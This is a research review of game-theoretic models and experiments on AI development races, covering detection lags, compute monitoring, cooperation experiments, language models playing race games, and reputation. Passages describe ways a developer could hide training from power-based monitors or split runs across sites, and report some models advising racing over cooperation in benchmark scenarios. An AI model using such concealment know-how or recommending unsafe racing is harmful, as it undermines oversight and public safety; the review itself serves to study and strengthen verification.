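Tan considers a different disagreement, in which each player believes its own system is safer. Suppose a player in his example gives its own system an 80% chance of working safely and its rival's 70%. Going first then seems to lower the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 20 when *D* is 200. This is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even a worthless system just to keep its rival from going first. This reason to deploy grows stronger as the feared disaster gets larger.

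## How quickly must rivals be able to see a breach?

In the pacing model, grim trigger keeps both firms on the safety line because each sees a breach the moment it happens. A real developer can train a stronger model in private and use it for weeks or months before anyone outside knows. It can build a lead during this detection lag, the time between when it changes course and when its rivals find out.

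### The longest lag that pacing survives

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag *L* to the model. A firm's new capability stays internal for that long before it becomes public, earns profit and creates risk. Each firm paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, and then races forever. A firm that breaches can therefore race for a period *L* while its rival still paces.

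With the numbers from the earlier example (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5) and a constant hazard λ above the safety line, a breach is worth

(1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*))/(1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*)/(2 + λ).

The first term is the profit from racing against a rival that still paces, and the second is the value of the mutual race that follows. Pacing is worth 0.4. For hazards between 0.5 and 1, the two are equal when the lag is

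L\* = ln[1.25/((1 − λ)(2 + λ))]/(1.5 + λ),

and pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than this. The table again treats one unit of time as ten years. Its last column shows the lead, in full-speed work, that a firm could build before its rival noticed.

| Hazard | L\* in model units | L\* in calendar time | Lead built unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0 | None | None |
| 6% a year | 0.088 | 10.5 months | 5 months |
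| 7% a year | 0.197 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
| 8% a year | 0.349 | 3.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 9% a year | 0.609 | 6.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 10% a year | No limit | No limit | No limit |

Rivals must detect a breach faster when the risk is lower, because the firm then gains more while the breach is hidden and loses less once its rival responds. A pacing firm's profit grows by 5% a year at no risk. If the firm races in secret, its own progress adds 20% and its pacing rival takes away 5%, so profit grows by 15%. Once the rival races too, growth falls to 10%. The hazard must be subtracted from both the 15% and the 10%. At a hazard of 9%, the breach yields 6% a year while it is hidden and 1% afterwards, so the firm gains one point a year over pacing and later loses four. At a hazard of 6%, it yields 9% and then 4%, so the firm gains four points and later loses only one.

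If the danger is 10% or more, a firm would not gain from a breach even if nobody ever discovered it. Below 5%, the firms would rather race openly than pace, so detection makes no difference. Monitoring therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, which is also when developers and governments are least likely to put up with it.

The limits in calendar time depend on how fast the industry moves. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, they would shrink to about seven months at the higher hazard and 32 days at the lower one. So a monitoring system that is fast enough today could become too slow if AI systems speed up research. A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

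The limit would be tighter still if a large enough lead could win outright. Suppose a lead of one year's full-speed work were enough. A firm racing in secret gains half a year on a pacing rival every year, so it would win after two years, and the six-year limit in the table would be too long. If three months' work were enough, rivals would have to notice and respond within six months.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model does no harm before its release. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues argue that internal use creates risks that rules for public releases may miss. Those risks would make a secret breach somewhat less attractive to the developer, because the danger would begin before the profits. But its rivals would face a danger they didn't know about and couldn't respond to.

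### When nobody wants to stop first

How quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped racing may also matter. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that stop permanently and learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that has heard nothing therefore can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

During the delay, a firm that stops first loses business because its technology stands still while its rival's improves, and the danger continues because the rival is still advancing. If news is slow enough, a firm's best reply to a rival that races until it hears something is to race as well. This creates an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both stop, so the result is a worst case rather than a forecast.

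In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, a disaster arrives after one unit of racing on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times current profit, and racing for ever is worth about 1.2 times. The equilibrium without an end exists if the average delay is longer than

(λ − α + β)/(*r*α),

which is 15 units here, with λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and *r* = 0.1. That is a very lenient limit. With an average delay of 15 units, the news has only about a 6% chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is still worth the gamble at that point because a mutual stop is so much better than a race. As in the pacing model, a greater danger makes the firms more tolerant of slow news.

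When news of a rival's actions arrives faster, the race always ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second because it can advance a little further while its rival stands still. This advantage shrinks as the delay in news shrinks, so firms do not hold out for long when the delay is short.

### Doubts about a rival's rationality

Both results assume that each firm knows its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever it learns. A firm could have the same doubt about a sane rival, since a developer that sincerely believed the danger was zero would behave the same way.

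The possible outcomes depend on the level of trust. The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same example with an average delay of two units.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Nobody ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms all stop at once, or nobody ever stops |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms can stop at once, and an endless race between them becomes unlikely |

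If there is an even chance that the rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%. In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects its rival to stop at the same time, but it will not stop first.

The percentages are low because, in this example, stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. They are not estimates of how much trust AI developers need.

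Faster news of a rival's decision to stop can make the outcome worse before it makes it better. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3% chance that its rival is rational, and news takes three units of time on average to arrive. Rational firms can then agree to stop at once, because racing on until the rival is confirmed to have stopped would take too long and be too dangerous. If the delay falls to one unit, the wait is short enough that each firm prefers to race on until it has confirmation. But if both wait, neither ever stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Once the delay falls to half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will soon hear of it and follow.

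This is a real objection to half-measures, but in the example it applies only when the chance that a rival is rational is between about 7% and 12%. Faster news would only help two developers who gave each other a one-in-five chance of being rational. But it cannot fully replace trust. If that chance is below about 5%, the firms race to ruin even if each can see instantly when the other stops.

### A rival's position and a rival's conduct

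Fudenberg and Koh's case for transparency is compatible with the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because the two are about different information. In the 2013 model, information usually made the race more dangerous. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the other does, so a leader that learns its rival's capability can work out how much safety it can choose without losing. With enmity at 0.5, a leader that knows it is 0.4 ahead accepts a 20% risk of disaster, and one that knows it is only 0.1 ahead accepts 80%. In the pacing model, the information is about whether the rival has kept to the agreed speed, and it can prevent a race because it arrives in time for a response.

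Even information about who is ahead does not always add to the danger. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against performance in a contest over a dangerous military technology. In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart and harder if they discover they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

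Public tests already reveal a lot about how capable rivals' models are, which is the riskier information to share, but they don't show whether a rival has secretly broken an agreed limit. An inspector could in principle report that a developer had stayed within the limit without publishing how capable its models were. The two kinds of information would not be completely separate, because some evidence of compliance, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run, also gives a clue to capability.

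### From the inside

Public releases are a slow way to learn what a developer is doing. Maheshwari and colleagues report that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. The true lag was longer, because the company had to train the model first. Six weeks is well within every non-zero limit in the table of hazards, but would be too long at the 6% hazard if all the rates were ten times as high.

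Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's internal systems. Fudenberg and Koh use them as their example of how firms might benefit from committing to reveal progress before deploying it. Existing assessments are less frequent. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, lists two rounds of risk assessment in 2026, one from February to March and one from August to October. A developer that changed course in April could have gone four months before the next round began.

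METR also tests individual models, sometimes in partnership with American developers, but a test of one model shows little about what else its developer is training. It tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, so those tests gave no information about the developers' internal work.

Staff can report a breach at any time, without waiting for an inspection. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If 200 people know, the first report comes after six months on average. If 20 people know, it takes five years. The 1% figure is a guess, and people in one team influence each other, but it is clear that reports tend to come sooner when more people know. Automated research could let a developer run a large secret project with very few people, which would weaken this check as the stakes rose.

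### From outside the building

Large training runs also leave a trace in a datacentre's power use. The chips alternate between heavy computing and communication about once a second, and the whole site's power draw rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. The inspector needs only a power meter that takes two readings a second and that the operator cannot tamper with.

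In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide, the method caught at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the method, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, an operator who hid training also needed between 93% and 267% more computing power to train an equally good model.

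A day is far shorter than any of the non-zero lag limits above. More importantly for an irreversible move, the alarm would come during training, so rivals could respond before the new model existed. But all the evidence comes from simulations, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. An inspector that checked 100 sites a day would expect a false alarm about every ten days, so an alarm should lead to an inspection and not directly to a race.

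The method's biggest gap for this purpose is that it is designed to detect training. A developer that handed its research over to AI systems would use much of its computing power to run existing models, as ordinary commercial services do. The AI systems' experiments might show up as training, but the handover itself might leave no distinctive trace in the power supply.

### Sites that nobody has declared

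Power meters help only at sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an agreement into checking that monitored sites comply, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They consider the first achievable because inspectors can combine cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work, and can have the chips switched off if doubts remain, which is much easier to verify than what the chips are doing.

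Tracking new chips also looks feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three firms produce the necessary memory.

Chips already in circulation are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, using public sources, located sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites, and a government with spies and satellites could surely find more. But hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones. One million missing chips would fill 100 sites of that size.

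Scattered chips would matter less if large training runs had to take place at a single site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an adversary could split a run across several smaller, innocent-looking data centres. It adds that advances in distributed training may make it hard to exempt sites with only a few hundred chips. Limiting how fast chips can exchange data might block large runs while still permitting ordinary use, but this approach has many drawbacks.

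Some checks work better than others when training is spread across sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists protected channels for whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip. It also suggests checking a data centre's design, as nuclear inspectors check a plant's, to make sure there are no hidden rooms.

None of this would reveal a new idea, such as a way to train a powerful model with much less computing power. A research team can do part of the work of finding one on a small number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to police research itself, some aimed at covert projects and others at organisations that have declared their work. They are ranked by an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks, and they are not a working system. For now, rivals could probably detect a large training run at a declared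 site within days, but they could not be confident of detecting a small secret project at all.

### The price of being seen

An inspector who can see enough to catch a breach may also see enough to help a rival. The location of a data centre is useful for checking compliance and also for sabotage. Access to internal models can confirm that a developer is pacing, but it can also make those models easier to steal. An agreement can therefore fail because its monitoring is too weak for the parties to trust it, or because the monitoring would reveal so much that they won't sign. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this trade-off between transparency and security helps to explain why arms-control agreements are rare.

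The pacing example roughly indicates how much exposure a developer would accept. If a race is the only alternative to inspections, a firm facing a hazard of 9% a year should accept them as long as it loses less than about 14% of the value of pacing as a result. At a hazard of 6%, racing is worth nearly as much as pacing, so the firm should accept inspections only if it loses less than 4%. The lower hazard also required much faster detection, which usually means more intrusive monitoring. Both effects make an agreement harder to reach when the danger is moderate.

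The solution is to find methods that reveal a breach and little else. A power meter outside the building comes close, because it records the pattern of computing activity without exposing the model or the data. Cryptographic proofs that a developer ran only the training it declared could do the same, if engineers can make them practical. An embedded evaluator sees far more, including trade secrets, so a developer would need great confidence in the evaluator's discretion. That may be possible between American companies, which share a legal system. American and Chinese companies are much less likely to let an evaluator chosen by the other country read their internal messages, so the two countries will probably have to rely more on meters, chip records and satellites, and accept that some small projects will stay hidden.

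## What do experiments show when a shared disaster threatens?

Monitoring can show a developer whether its rivals are holding back, but the developer must still decide whether to hold back itself. Experimenters have studied that decision by giving members of a group money, which they all lose unless the group does enough to prevent a simulated disaster. Most of these experiments imitate climate change, and a few recent ones imitate an AI race.

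### Six people and 120 euros

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, asked whether a group will reach a common target when every member suffers if the group fails. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

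A player who pays a fair share of €20 has €20 left. If nobody pays, each player keeps on average €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and €4 when it is 90%, so paying together is clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Even then, a player who pays €20 into a fund that fails keeps on average only €2, so everyone paying and nobody paying are both equilibria.

Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the risk was 90%, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated the 90% version. That is a poor result, because players needed little trust in each other for paying to make sense. If each player could pay only €20 or nothing, paying would be the better choice for anyone at least 11% sure that all five others would pay.

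But each player could pay up to €40, so three generous people could fill the fund alone, and the others could hope they would. AI developers have less reason to hope that others will rescue them, since one reckless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

Communication helped groups whose players started out unequal. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version of the game in which a computer made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while the other three paid nothing, which left them richer. When the players took over, the richer three still paid much less than the others. Groups avoided the disaster far more often if players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay. The richer players used these announcements to offer to make up the difference,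 and the poorer players trusted them.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent the disaster. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared a known danger threshold with an uncertain one. When groups knew the threshold, they almost always avoided the disaster, even if they were unsure how much damage it would do, but when they were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed.

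A later experiment by the same researchers, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, shows how much uncertainty it takes. Groups of ten played a single round. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip anyone bought paid each player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

If the threshold is 150 chips and the group has 149, one more expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and saves them €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, that chip has only a 1% chance of being the one that reaches it. That chance is worth 15 cents to the buyer, and the ordinary return on the chip brings the total to 20 cents. A selfish player therefore keeps the €1, although the chip is worth €2 to the group.

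| Where the threshold may lie | Value of a decisive or possibly decisive €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Groups succeeded only in the versions where contributing the chip could earn back its cost. With ten groups in each version, the difference between the 80% and 40% success rates is imprecise, but all 30 groups facing the three wider ranges failed.

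If players know the threshold, each player's share is decisive when the others pay theirs, so the players need only assurance that everyone else will pay. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, each contribution slightly lowers everyone's risk, but only the contributor pays for it. Players are then tempted to free-ride, meaning to benefit from others' contributions without making their own, so they need enforcement.

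Hurlstone and colleagues tested a version of the game in which some groups received better information partway through. They gave 240 people, in groups of six, $40 each and ten rounds to prevent a disaster that would take 90% of whatever they had left. Some groups knew that they had to contribute $120 in total to prevent it. The others knew only that the required total lay between $0 and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups received a warning that narrowed the range to either $84–156 or $108–132.

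The narrower warning increased cooperation and seemed to reduce disasters, but not reliably. The incentives help explain why. If selfish players shared the cost equally, they would stop contributing at about $124 after the narrower warning, leaving roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster. After the wider warning, they would stop at about $98, leaving about a four-in-five chance.

Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. Hurlstone and colleagues report that in experiments with a known threshold, players proposed, pledged and paid similar amounts. When the threshold was uncertain, they tended to pledge less than they had proposed for the group, and then to pay less than they had pledged.

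### Which case does AI resemble?

AI looks much more like the uncertain case. Climate scientists can at least give a range. Hurlstone and colleagues cite an estimate that the polar ice sheets would be endangered at a carbon dioxide level somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. That range extends 22% either side of its midpoint, and groups in the chip experiment failed when the range extended only 7% either side. AI researchers have no agreed measure for stating such a range, and some doubt that a threshold exists. The capability thresholds in developers' safety rules mark when a company will add safeguards, not where a disaster becomes possible.

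This is a reason to be cautious about Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, in which both firms know where the safety line is. Real developers could agree to pace themselves and still disagree about whether they had crossed the line.

A large enough loss could outweigh the uncertainty, however. If each member of a failed group in the chip experiment had lost €95 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have paid for itself even with the widest range. A chief executive who expects a disaster to kill everyone may therefore hold back even without knowing where the danger starts. Hurlstone and colleagues also report that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold, so warning that a threshold exists may still encourage cooperation even if its location is unknown.

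### An idealised AI race

The climate games have no prize for getting ahead. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) models an idealised AI race for such a prize, in which companies develop either safely or unsafely. An unsafe company moves *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

The main regions follow from a simple case in which the prize is much larger than all other earnings. Let the prize be worth 1 per round in a race between two safe companies, so each expects 0.5. Two unsafe companies finish sooner and each expect *s*(1 − *p*)/2 per round. If only one company is unsafe, it expects *s*(1 − *p*) per round and its rival gets nothing.

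Two safe companies earn more than two unsafe ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But companies in the model copy whichever strategy earns more, and when half of them are safe, safety earns more only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Risk of a setback | What spreads | What would pay companies better |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development |
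| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development |
| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development |

The middle region is the only one that is a social dilemma, so a rule requiring safety would leave the companies better off only in that region. The table counts only the companies' earnings, and harm to anyone else would justify a rule at lower risks.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. They played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a safe move advanced a company one step, while an unsafe move advanced it 1.5 steps and earned more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

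Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that had been unsafe.

The next table gives the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round, and the share of people's actual choices that were unsafe from the second round on.

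| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

If players had to stick to one choice, the two riskier versions would be stag hunts. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always developed safely would earn almost nine times as much as two who never did, yet people still chose unsafe development more than half the time.

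Players' choices make more sense when they can mix safe and unsafe moves. Against a rival that always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race where the risk of a setback can reach 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk, and the player can expect about 99 units instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% version later, after people did not behave as they had modeled. People's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

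The rival's last move predicted players' choices much better. For a player who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After both players had been safe, those who were ahead tended to play safer, but that result was barely significant in one analysis and not in another. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, less safe. The researchers had not planned any of these analyses in advance, so another experiment should test the patterns.

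### Language models in the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to AI language models. It compared 60 player records from each of seven models with 340 human records, using the same three risk levels. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

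Behaviour differed even when averages were similar. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but a rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, was of little use in predicting the model's. Pham and colleagues also sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while every record from Claude Opus 5 fell into one of only two.

Some models' choices also changed with the risk much more than people's did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option nearly every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 100% of the time at the lowest risk and 54% at the highest. GPT-5-nano's rate barely changed, staying between 12% and 15%.

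The wording of the instructions could matter even more. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive as daring instead of cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated board would therefore largely reflect how the experimenter described its members.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. The larger models may well do better, but Pham and colleagues report this check only for Qwen2.5-7B.

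Only the two small OpenAI models were tested in larger races, 180 in all. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of group size, because the payoffs changed too. If every company chose safely, each gained 0.33 units a round in a group of three but lost 0.2 in a group of five.

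### Models as advisers

Language models are poor stand-ins for people, but their own behaviour matters if executives or officials ask them for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on simple two-player games. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits.

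Overall, the models failed in 39% of cases to choose the action that was best for both sides combined. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 chose that action 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2% of the time. But an adviser that recommends racing in a prisoner's dilemma may be acting in its client's interest.

The stag hunt results are more worrying because in those games the client also does best if both sides cooperate. The models chose cooperation only 57% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 only 31%. Not cooperating could still be sensible for a client who distrusts the rival, so the low rates reflect caution as well as bad advice.

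GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios and decided which ones to keep. Developers have since released much stronger models, so the exact scores are probably out of date, but the spread between models suggests that a government's choice of AI adviser could affect whether it cooperates. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved results by up to 31%.

### From students to boards

Experiments cannot create a real disaster, and the stakes in these were as small as in the repeated two-player experiments. Many players were also strangers who could not talk freely. Executives and ministers can negotiate for months, which should help them cooperate, but they also answer to investors or voters, who may punish them for conceding too much. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three. This was a little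 closer to negotiation between real governments, but three students are still very different from a cabinet.

Another weakness of the race experiments as evidence about catastrophe is that a setback hurt only the winner, so a careful player who lost the race was safe. The experiments show how people respond to a rival's risky move, but not whether fear of a shared disaster would stop them from copying it.

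In one respect, the climate games are closer to an AI disaster than the repeated two-player experiments, because Hurlstone's groups played only one game. Here too, the differences between versions are a better guide than the success rates. The effect of an uncertain threshold is the most likely to carry over to AI, because it appeared in several experiments with different rules and follows from incentives that boards and governments would also face.

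## Does reputation make developers keep their word?

A developer needs staff, customers, investors and the tolerance of governments, and any of these groups can withdraw its support if the developer breaks its word to someone else. The damage to its reputation can therefore hurt the developer even if no rival starts racing in return.

### Help from third parties

Biologists use the term indirect reciprocity for help that a third person repays. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) models a population in which players meet in random pairs and rarely meet the same partner again. In each pair, one player can give up an amount *c* so that the other gains a larger amount *b*. Helping raises the helper's image score by one, and refusing lowers it by one. Players use these scores to decide whom to help.

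In one simulation, 100 players had an average of 2.5 such meetings per generation, with *b* at 1 and *c* at 0.1. Players who earned more left more offspring. They started with a random mix of strategies, and after 166 generations all of them followed the rule of helping anyone with a score of zero or higher.

Reputation works only if word gets round. Suppose a player learns a partner's record with probability *q*. Refusing to help saves *c*, but a later partner who knows about the refusal will withhold *b*. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if *qb* is larger than *c*, or

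*q* > *c*/*b*,

which is 10% in the simulation. Nowak and Sigmund show that cooperation cannot last below this limit.

Cooperation does not always last above the limit either. When Nowak and Sigmund let some offspring try a random strategy, players who helped everybody gradually replaced those who helped only the deserving. Selfish players then exploited the generous ones until stricter players returned. Customers weaken reputation in the same way when they buy the best AI model regardless of what its maker has done.

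### Acting reliable until the end

A selfish player who wants to look reliable may also have a good record. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* how such a player can make cooperation last longer in a game with a known last round. If its partner thinks there is a small chance that the player can only play tit-for-tat, a selfish player has a reason to play tit-for-tat. If it breached while its partner was cooperating, the partner would know it was selfish, and both would then breach in every remaining round.

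Suppose each round is worth 1 to each player if both cooperate and 0 if both breach, while a player who breaches alone gets 1.5 and the other gets −1. If the partner believes there is a 10% chance that the other player is genuinely playing tit-for-tat, the proof guarantees that a selfish player will imitate that strategy as long as more than 72 rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose, so the imitation may last until much nearer the end. The maximum number of rounds with a breach also does not depend on the length of the game. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

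If a selfish player imitates a genuine cooperator perfectly, its partner learns nothing from its good behaviour. A partner that was 10% confident at the start that the other player was genuine is still 10% confident after fifty rounds of cooperation. A developer's spotless record is therefore poor evidence of what it would do on the last move that matters.

A kept promise is better evidence of reliability if a selfish developer would probably have broken it. Suppose observers think a developer is equally likely to be reliable or selfish. They also think a reliable developer would always keep a certain promise that requires a sacrifice, but a selfish one would keep it only a quarter of the time. If the developer keeps the promise, their confidence that it is reliable should rise from 50% to 80%.

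### A common pool and a good name

*Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’* (Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck, 2002) tested whether people contribute to a common good to protect their reputation. The researchers divided 114 first-year students into 19 groups of six. Each student started with 20 German marks (DM) and played under a pseudonym.

The students played two games. In the pool game, each could pay in DM 2.50. The experimenters doubled the pool and split it among all six players, so a contributor got back only DM 0.83 of each payment. In the helping game, a player could give up DM 2.50 so that another received DM 4. The recipient could never help that player in return, but everyone could see how each potential recipient had behaved in both games.

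Ten groups alternated between the pool game and the helping game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight rounds of the pool game, then eight of the helping game. Contributions to the pool fell sharply in these nine groups but did not fall significantly in the alternating groups, whose members also earned more. Players were more likely to refuse help to someone who had just refused to pay into the pool.

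All the groups then played four more rounds of the pool game. The experimenters told ten groups that no more helping rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups declined. Contributions did not decline in the nine groups that were told nothing. The players protected their reputations only while they might still need them, which is discouraging for any move that frees a developer from needing others.

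Punishment was also unusually cheap in this experiment, because players saved DM 2.50 by refusing to help a selfish player. By contrast, a researcher who leaves an AI developer in protest may give up a salary and shares, and a customer who boycotts the best model has to use a worse one.

### When a good name loses its value

Reputation deters a breach if a developer expects to lose more in future dealings than it gains from the breach. Suppose a breach gains 10, but staff, customers and investors would end dealings worth 40 to the developer if they found out. Reputation then deters the breach if the chance of discovery is above 10/40, or 25%. This is Nowak and Sigmund's condition applied to a company.

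Now suppose the breach also has a probability *w* of bringing a decisive lead, after which the developer needs nobody's goodwill, and that such a lead is worth a further 100. If discovery is certain, reputation deters the breach only if

40(1 − *w*) > 10 + 100*w*,

which means that *w* must be below about 21%. If the chance of discovery is only one half, the limit falls to about 8%. The prize accounts for most of this. If a decisive lead brought only freedom from punishment, and discovery were certain, reputation would work until *w* reached 75%.

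A developer would probably not stop needing all its audiences at the same time. If AI systems did its research, it would need fewer researchers, and if it earned more by using its best model than by selling access to it, it would need fewer customers. It would still need chips, electricity and a country to operate in, so suppliers and governments might keep their influence longest. Every audience would have more influence if it heard about the move beforehand, while the developer still needed it.

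### Who is watching?

The people who could punish a developer see very different parts of what it does.

| Audience | What it can observe | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Training plans, internal models, skipped tests | Labour and silence |
| Customers | Released models and public incidents | Revenue |
| Investors | Accounts, share prospectuses and announced delays | Capital |
| Governments | Developers' reports and whatever officials may inspect | Contracts and permission to operate |
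| Rivals | Public releases and published promises | Their own restraint |

Staff see more of what a developer does than outsiders do, and they see it sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he uses this by asking recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the resulting pressure a "Race to the Top" and thinks it sometimes works through customers and the media too.

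This is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence, so it is weak evidence of the effect's strength. thezvi's reply to the essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice matters to them, which would mislead the other companies.

A decision that improves a developer's reputation among safety researchers may damage it among shareholders. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's blog post, Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

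### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish rules for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined later, and twelve companies had published policies by the time of its count, so at least eight of the twenty had not.

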